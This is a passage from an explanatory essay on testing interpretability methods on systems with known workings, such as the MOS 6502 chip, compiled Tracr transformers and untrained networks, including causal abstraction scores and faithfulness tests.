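- Many networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. By Olah's estimate, the early layers of one image network have about 1,000, against 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.
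- They can generate an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, starting from random noise. If a whole dog's head emerges, the neuron probably responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur.
- They can switch neurons off, force them to any value or edit single connections.
- Different teams can study exactly the same network.

The simulated chip offered most of this, including repeated circuits such as the eight columns of the adder. But revealing inputs were hard to generate, because the simulation had no joystick and a switch that is either on or off gives no hint that an input is getting closer to activating it. So full access is not enough by itself. Researchers can also record and repeat a language model's training history, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes a field with many intriguing results and little agreement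 on an overall framework.

Olah's best reply is that researchers can use this access to read algorithms directly off the weights. Nobody in the chip study tried to read the circuitry this way by hand, although Shirriff, who knew what to look for, did so for the chip's overflow circuit. Olah cites a team that rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced its version into the original. This comes close to meeting the replacement standard of understanding and goes well beyond what the seven analyses of the chip achieved. It is much less clear whether people can do the same for a large language model.

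Olah spoke to neuroscientists at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that if researchers can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out the brain. The article's answer to whether scientists can understand the system is "No" for the radio and the microprocessor, and "Maybe?" for a chatbot.

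### Engineered parts and learned parts

Petrucco, a neuroscientist who studies rodent brains, thinks the chip was a misleading test. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay he updated in 2026, he argues that engineers deliberately keep the layers of a computer independent. Transistor designers and video game programmers can ignore each other's work because a stable interface lets either side make changes without disturbing the other. It would therefore be surprising if a transistor's activity revealed much about the game on the screen.

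Training a neural network works differently. At each step, an algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight w would affect the network's error L, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Performance on the task therefore directly shapes every weight, whereas the 6502 was not shaped by the games it ran. Petrucco believes that this gradual process, like learning in a brain, ties the parts of the system more closely to the world. He cites human neurons that respond to a particular celebrity and the many interpretable units and features researchers have found in networks.

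If he is right, the same method deserves more trust in a network than on a chip. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test flags 90% of the units that really track some quantity and 5% of those that don't. If 1% of 10,000 units track it, the test flags 90 of them and 495 others, so about 15% of its findings are right. If 30% track it, the test flags 2,700 of them and 350 others, so about 89% are right. The method's failure rate on the chip therefore doesn't automatically carry over to networks.

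Finding interpretable units isn't enough to establish the higher figure, because the brightness-tuned transistors looked interpretable too. Petrucco's better evidence is that researchers can steer a network's behaviour predictably by changing its features. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened the activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, and the model began turning conversations to the bridge. Jonas and Kording didn't run this kind of test on the brightness-tuned transistors. In their lesion experiments, they checked only whether a game drew its first frame. Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not how the network computes with it. Training also doesn't ensure that each unit represents one thing, and many units respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

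Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a program's binary code, and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs the code. In these terms, Jonas and Kording studied the machine, while an interpretability researcher studies something closer to the game. Deleting an instruction from Donkey Kong's code would harm only Donkey Kong, so it would be right to say that the instruction belonged to that game. But a language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an ablation that harms one task may still have damaged something general, like an adder.

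Petrucco doesn't claim this is full understanding. He thinks neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world, in both brains and language models, and can sometimes use them to change behaviour. But they can't explain how an outcome arises in either one as clearly as they can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that there may be no short description of what a trained network knows, a problem that the chip didn't have. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge sits in millions of weights.

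Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. A rule that eliminated half of those games would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because much of what a network has to learn about the world is arbitrary. They therefore recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, which people can state briefly.

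The 6502 chip is an easy test for these methods because it has a short explanation, one that undergraduates learn, but the methods did not find it. If a trained network has no such explanation, even perfect methods won't find one.

The argument is stronger against a complete account of a network than against an account of one behaviour. A dictionary contains many arbitrary facts, but the procedure for looking up a word is simple. Language models learn at least one simple procedure of this kind, called induction: if word B followed word A earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A, even if the pair never appeared in training. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that such algorithms stay fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carry them out change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more general conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism,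 which holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

Lillicrap and Kording wrote that understanding a trained image network might eventually be possible, and encouraged researchers to try "in tight analogy with microprocessors". Their preferred approach has gained support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and calls for more work on how and why they form. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, reports that a large group of computational neuroscientists want to explain the brain by its architecture and learning algorithm.

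Kording has since become more hopeful about wiring diagrams. *What I built, what shifted my priors, and why I'm optimistic* (Kording, 2026) describes a model of the fly's visual system that predicts how neurons of many types respond to what the fly sees. The modelers started from the connectome, added a hypothesis about what the circuit computes, and used machine learning to estimate the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses. The chip analyses had a complete wiring diagram but no such hypothesis.

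## Have interpretability methods been tested on systems whose workings are known?

As a remedy, Jonas and Kording proposed that researchers validate analysis methods on complex systems whose workings are known, and they offered the simulated chip as one such system. They argued that scientific fields often do well when people can measure a project's progress. Machine learning and statistics lacked good large, complex datasets with known ground truth, and the simulator could produce such data in any quantity. Jonas and Kording also warned against overfitting, which here would mean tuning a method until it works well on the 6502 but not on other systems.

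### Back to the chip

Kording took up the proposal with a colleague. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, asked whether a computer could learn to recognise cause and effect on the 6502 from recordings alone. They needed the right answers first. The netlist shows which transistors share a wire but not which one influences the other, so they measured influence by experiment. They changed the state of transistor i, let the chip run for half a clock cycle, and compared every other transistor j with its record from an undisturbed run:

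effect of i on j = average of |xⱼ (disturbed) − xⱼ (undisturbed)|

Any effect above zero counted as a causal link. They kept the window short because a disturbance soon spreads through the chip and can return to where it started. They repeated the experiment in 320 stretches of recording, each time on every transistor whose behaviour in that stretch was distinct.

These experiments showed why single lesions are hard to interpret. Disturbing transistor 134 changed nothing else at the moment tested, although wires connect it to other parts. Disturbing transistor 452, which acts on the chip's clock wiring, changed many others at one moment but far fewer at two earlier moments. The lesions in the original study lasted for the whole run, so their results combined the effects from all these moments.

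Wang and Kording then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict from recordings of two transistors whether the first affects the second. They trained it on half of the chip's transistors during Donkey Kong and tested it on the other half at times not used in training. Because real links are rare (about 300 among 36,000 pairs in the first stretch), they used average precision, which is the share of reported links that are real, averaged as the method reports more of the real ones. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of pairs that are real links.

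| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The transformer did about as well on two games it had not been trained on as on Donkey Kong, so it had learned something about the chip and not just about one program. The choice of score greatly affected how the methods compared. On a more common measure, which is less sensitive to false alarms when real links are rare, correlation scored 0.87 on Donkey Kong and the transformer 0.97, which could have made the two methods look nearly equal.

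This is a clear improvement on Granger causality, but it relies on many known answers from the same kind of system. In a brain, researchers would have to get those answers by disturbing neurons. Wang and Kording also tried the approach on simulated brain scans. It scored 0.97 on one simulation, against 0.47 for the best of ten conventional methods, but did less well on three simulations whose dynamics were very different from those in its training data. Like Granger causality, it produces only a list of links.

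Hardware engineers try to work out what a circuit does from its netlist, for example to find malicious circuitry hidden in a chip. They start with knowledge that the neuroscience methods did not use. One established technique compares images of a chip with a library of visual patterns for standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of circuits. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers in this field, 77 of them on analysing netlists, and found that it too lacks shared benchmarks. They examined all 30 sets of tools or data that researchers in the field had published and could reproduce the key results with only seven. The tools ran, but other materials were missing, including the ground truth in some cases.

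### Artificial networks as test subjects

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed using trained networks as a test bed, which may suit neuroscientists who think a chip is too unlike a brain. The units in these networks are loosely modelled on neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. The test can be fair even if the network and the brain work differently. A tool can show that two species solve the same task in different ways, and a tool validated on a network could likewise show that the brain works differently from the network.

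Nobody knows how most trained networks work, and Lindsay considers this an advantage for testing methods. Researchers who know the answer in advance may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge led them to it. This is a reasonable worry about the chip study's best result, since Jonas and Kording recognised the clock by comparing components with a list of known signals. Simple test data also favours methods that find simple mechanisms, and a trained network may use a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

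Lindsay wants to test interpretability tools with experiments instead of ground truth. A researcher applies the tool, turns its output into a hypothesis about how the network works, and predicts the result of a new experiment on the same network. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced "a possible narrative, but not an accurate one". For instance, someone who believed that a 6502 transistor sets the brightness of the screen would have to predict how the picture changes when that transistor is forced on.

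By 2022, studies of neural networks had cast doubt on some standard tools. Several found that how sharply individual units are tuned matters much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and that strong tuning can even accompany worse performance. Another study examined a method that compares two systems by which inputs each treats as similar. The method's results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function, whereas analyzing how activity changes over time gave more consistent insights.

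Lindsay later developed the idea with the computer scientist David Bau in a paper in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Northeastern University's notice of the paper, quotes them calling the exercise a "much-needed test of the abilities of these tools".

A wrong explanation can predict many experiments correctly, so successful predictions are weaker evidence than a match with a known answer. Interpretability researchers have therefore also built networks whose algorithms they know.

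### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, converts a short program written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The transformer isn't trained, so researchers can tell from the program what each part does.

One such program ranks the numbers in a sequence. The rank of each number is the count of other numbers in the sequence that are smaller:

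rankᵢ = number of positions j ≠ i where tokenⱼ < tokenᵢ

For the sequence 7, 3, 9 the ranks are 1, 0, 2.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the compiled transformer has 40 parts and six of them do the ranking. A researcher runs a circuit-finding method on it, and the method returns eight parts. Five of those eight do the ranking, so the method's precision is 5/8, or 63%. It found five of the six true parts, so its recall is 5/6, or 83%. On an ordinary language model, the researcher could get a similar list but couldn't calculate either figure, because the true parts aren't known.

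A full explanation of a system must state what its parts compute, not just list them. To test one, researchers need a score that rates correct explanations above wrong ones, and it isn't obvious which score to use. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty scores on ten systems with agreed explanations, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the ranking transformer and the MOS 6502. They paired the chip's transistor simulation with descriptions at the levels of logic gates and instructions. They then made broken versions of each pairing and checked whether each score could distinguish valid pairings from broken ones.

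Existing benchmarks are usually less demanding than this. Méloux and colleagues note that SAEBench rates sparse autoencoders on how well they separate features and reconstruct a network's activity, and that RAVEL measures how well an intervention changes one attribute without disturbing others. A method could score well on either and still recover the wrong causal structure.

### Testing an explanation by intervening

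The scores that worked best use an idea called causal abstraction. An explanation is valid, on this view, if a change to one of its variables has the same result as the corresponding change inside the real system. For the ranking transformer, the test goes as follows:

1. Choose a change, such as setting the first number to 3.
2. Use the explanation's formula to work out the new ranks.
3. Make the matching change to the transformer's internal activity and run it.
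4. Translate the transformer's resulting activity back into ranks and compare.

The average disagreement over many random changes is the causal abstraction error:

CAE = average of D(E(change), τ(M(matching change)))

Here E gives the explanation's result, M gives the system's result, τ translates the system's activity into the explanation's terms, and D measures the distance between the two results. A correct explanation scores zero, apart from noise.

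One wrong explanation of the ranking program still gives the right ranks for many sequences. It follows the correct formula unless the first number is the smallest, in which case it gives that number the highest rank instead of 0. For 7, 3, 9 it gives 1, 0, 2, which is correct. For 3, 7, 9 it gives 2, 1, 2 instead of 0, 1, 2.

In a random sequence of ℓ different numbers, the first is the smallest with probability 1/ℓ. The chance that n random tests all miss the error is therefore

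(1 − 1/ℓ)ⁿ.

With five numbers, it takes 14 tests to bring this below 5%. Méloux and colleagues measured how many tests were needed for sequences of up to 15 numbers and found that the total grew in proportion to the length, as they had predicted, at roughly 2.5 tests per number. The size of the transformer mattered little. The number of tests needed depends on how rarely the explanation is wrong. By the same arithmetic, an error that affects one input in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random tests to find with 95% confidence.

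### Which scores worked?

Scores that only compare an explanation's outputs with the system's were unreliable, because a broken explanation can produce the same outputs as a correct one. Scores based on information, including probe accuracy, were also unreliable. Only causal scores reliably separated valid from invalid explanations, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

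The parts an explanation leaves out can matter. Suppose someone claims that a circuit's output copies its input A, but the circuit also contains a part z that reverses A whenever z is 1. In normal use z stays at 0, so the claim correctly predicts every output, even when someone changes A. The claim also implies that z can't make a difference, and only forcing z to 1 reveals that this is wrong. Researchers call this kind of intervention a test of faithfulness.

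Méloux and colleagues planted six faults that ordinary observation would miss or that appear only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, a score other researchers developed for neural networks, detected two of them. It is measured by copying activity between runs, as in activation patching, and checking only the final output. The causal abstraction error detected all six faults, but missed two when the faithfulness test was left out. About 30 interventions were enough on most systems.

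The faithfulness test fills the omitted parts with random values, which can push a system into states it would never reach on its own, and a correct explanation may then look wrong. In one of the six experiments, this made the fault harder to detect. It is debatable whether such states should count. If z always stays at 0, many people would accept the claim that the output copies A.

The result for the 6502 is encouraging but quite limited. It shows that a score can identify a correct account of the chip, which none of the seven original analyses could do. But Méloux and colleagues wrote that account themselves, along with the map from transistors to gates and instructions. A neuroscientist who didn't know about gates would have had no account to test. The same team designed both the winning score and the faults it had to detect, so it would be useful to test the score on faults that other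 people have chosen.

### Networks with nothing to find

Another check is to run a method on an untrained network, whose weights are random. If the method produces equally convincing explanations of the untrained and trained networks, its explanation of the trained one can't be evidence of what that network has learned.

Many methods can fail this check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares three authors with the 2026 benchmark, reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

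One cause is that the method is too flexible. A linear probe on 1,000 units can generally fit any set of yes-or-no labels for 1,000 sentences, even labels chosen by coin toss. Testing on new sentences exposes this, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels will do no better than chance.

Testing on new sentences doesn't expose the other cause, which is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Different words produce different activity in the network, so a probe can learn to detect the word "Paris" even in new sentences. A sparse autoencoder may likewise find a feature that is active only for one word. These findings are true, but they come from the text and don't require the network to have learned anything.

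The remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results. Suppose a probe for some grammatical property is right 92% of the time on the trained network and 90% on the untrained one. Training then accounts for at most a small part of the probe's accuracy. If the probe is right only 55% of the time on the untrained network, the case that training made the property easier to read is much stronger. Even then, the network might not use the property, and testing whether it does would still require an intervention.

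### Several explanations for one network

Interventions don't always settle which explanation is right. Suppose a small network outputs 1 when two binary inputs, A and B, are different, and 0 when they are the same. Its middle layer only copies A and B, and its last layer compares them.

A researcher might claim instead that the middle layer has already done the comparison. Their map from activity to meaning labels the layer "different" if its two units have different values and "same" if the values match. When they set the layer to "different" (1 and 0, or 0 and 1), the output is 1, as they predicted. When they set it to "same" (0 and 0, or 1 and 1), the output is 0. The claim puts the comparison in the wrong layer, yet it passes every test with a causal abstraction error of zero, and the correct account also passes.

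The problem is that the researcher's map computes the comparison. Allowing only simple maps would prevent this, because no weighted sum of A and B with a single cut-off can separate "different" from "same". But a network may store some quantities in a complicated way, which simple maps would miss. If any map is allowed, a researcher can read almost anything into a layer that keeps its inputs distinct, as layers with random weights often do.

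Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not prevent this, because it applies to an explanation together with its map, and someone can make the map complicated enough to pass. They require each part of the system to belong to only one variable, test the omitted parts and change several variables at once. These measures make such maps harder to construct but don't rule them out. They leave open how to choose among valid explanations, for example by preferring the simpler one.

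### Known or realistic?

All tests of this kind involve a trade-off. If researchers train a network in the ordinary way, they can't be certain that it learned the algorithm they expected. They can instead make it run an algorithm they chose, so that they know what an interpretability method should find, but then the network may be unlike the ones they want to understand.

Tracr's networks are never trained. The InterpBench benchmark trains its networks but makes them follow a known algorithm. This is closer to normal practice, although the special training could make the mechanism easier or harder to find than a naturally learned one. Another compromise is to train a small network in the ordinary way on a simple task, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). There are few plausible ways to do modular addition, so researchers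 can check the network against each of them, but the task is much simpler than what a language model does.

Because of this trade-off, a high score on such a benchmark means less than a high score in image recognition, where the benchmark measures something close to the actual task. A method could do well on compiled networks because they are unusually tidy, or do badly merely because it was built for the untidy mixtures of features in large trained networks.

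The 6502 avoids part of the problem because engineers designed it to sell, not to suit a method of analysis, and people still know exactly how it works. But it is still an engineered system, so testing a method on it can't show how well the method works on mechanisms that come from training.

Blind tests would help with Lindsay's worry that knowing the answer will lead people to it. One team would build a mechanism into a network, and another would look for it without knowing what it was. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future versions of their benchmark include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.
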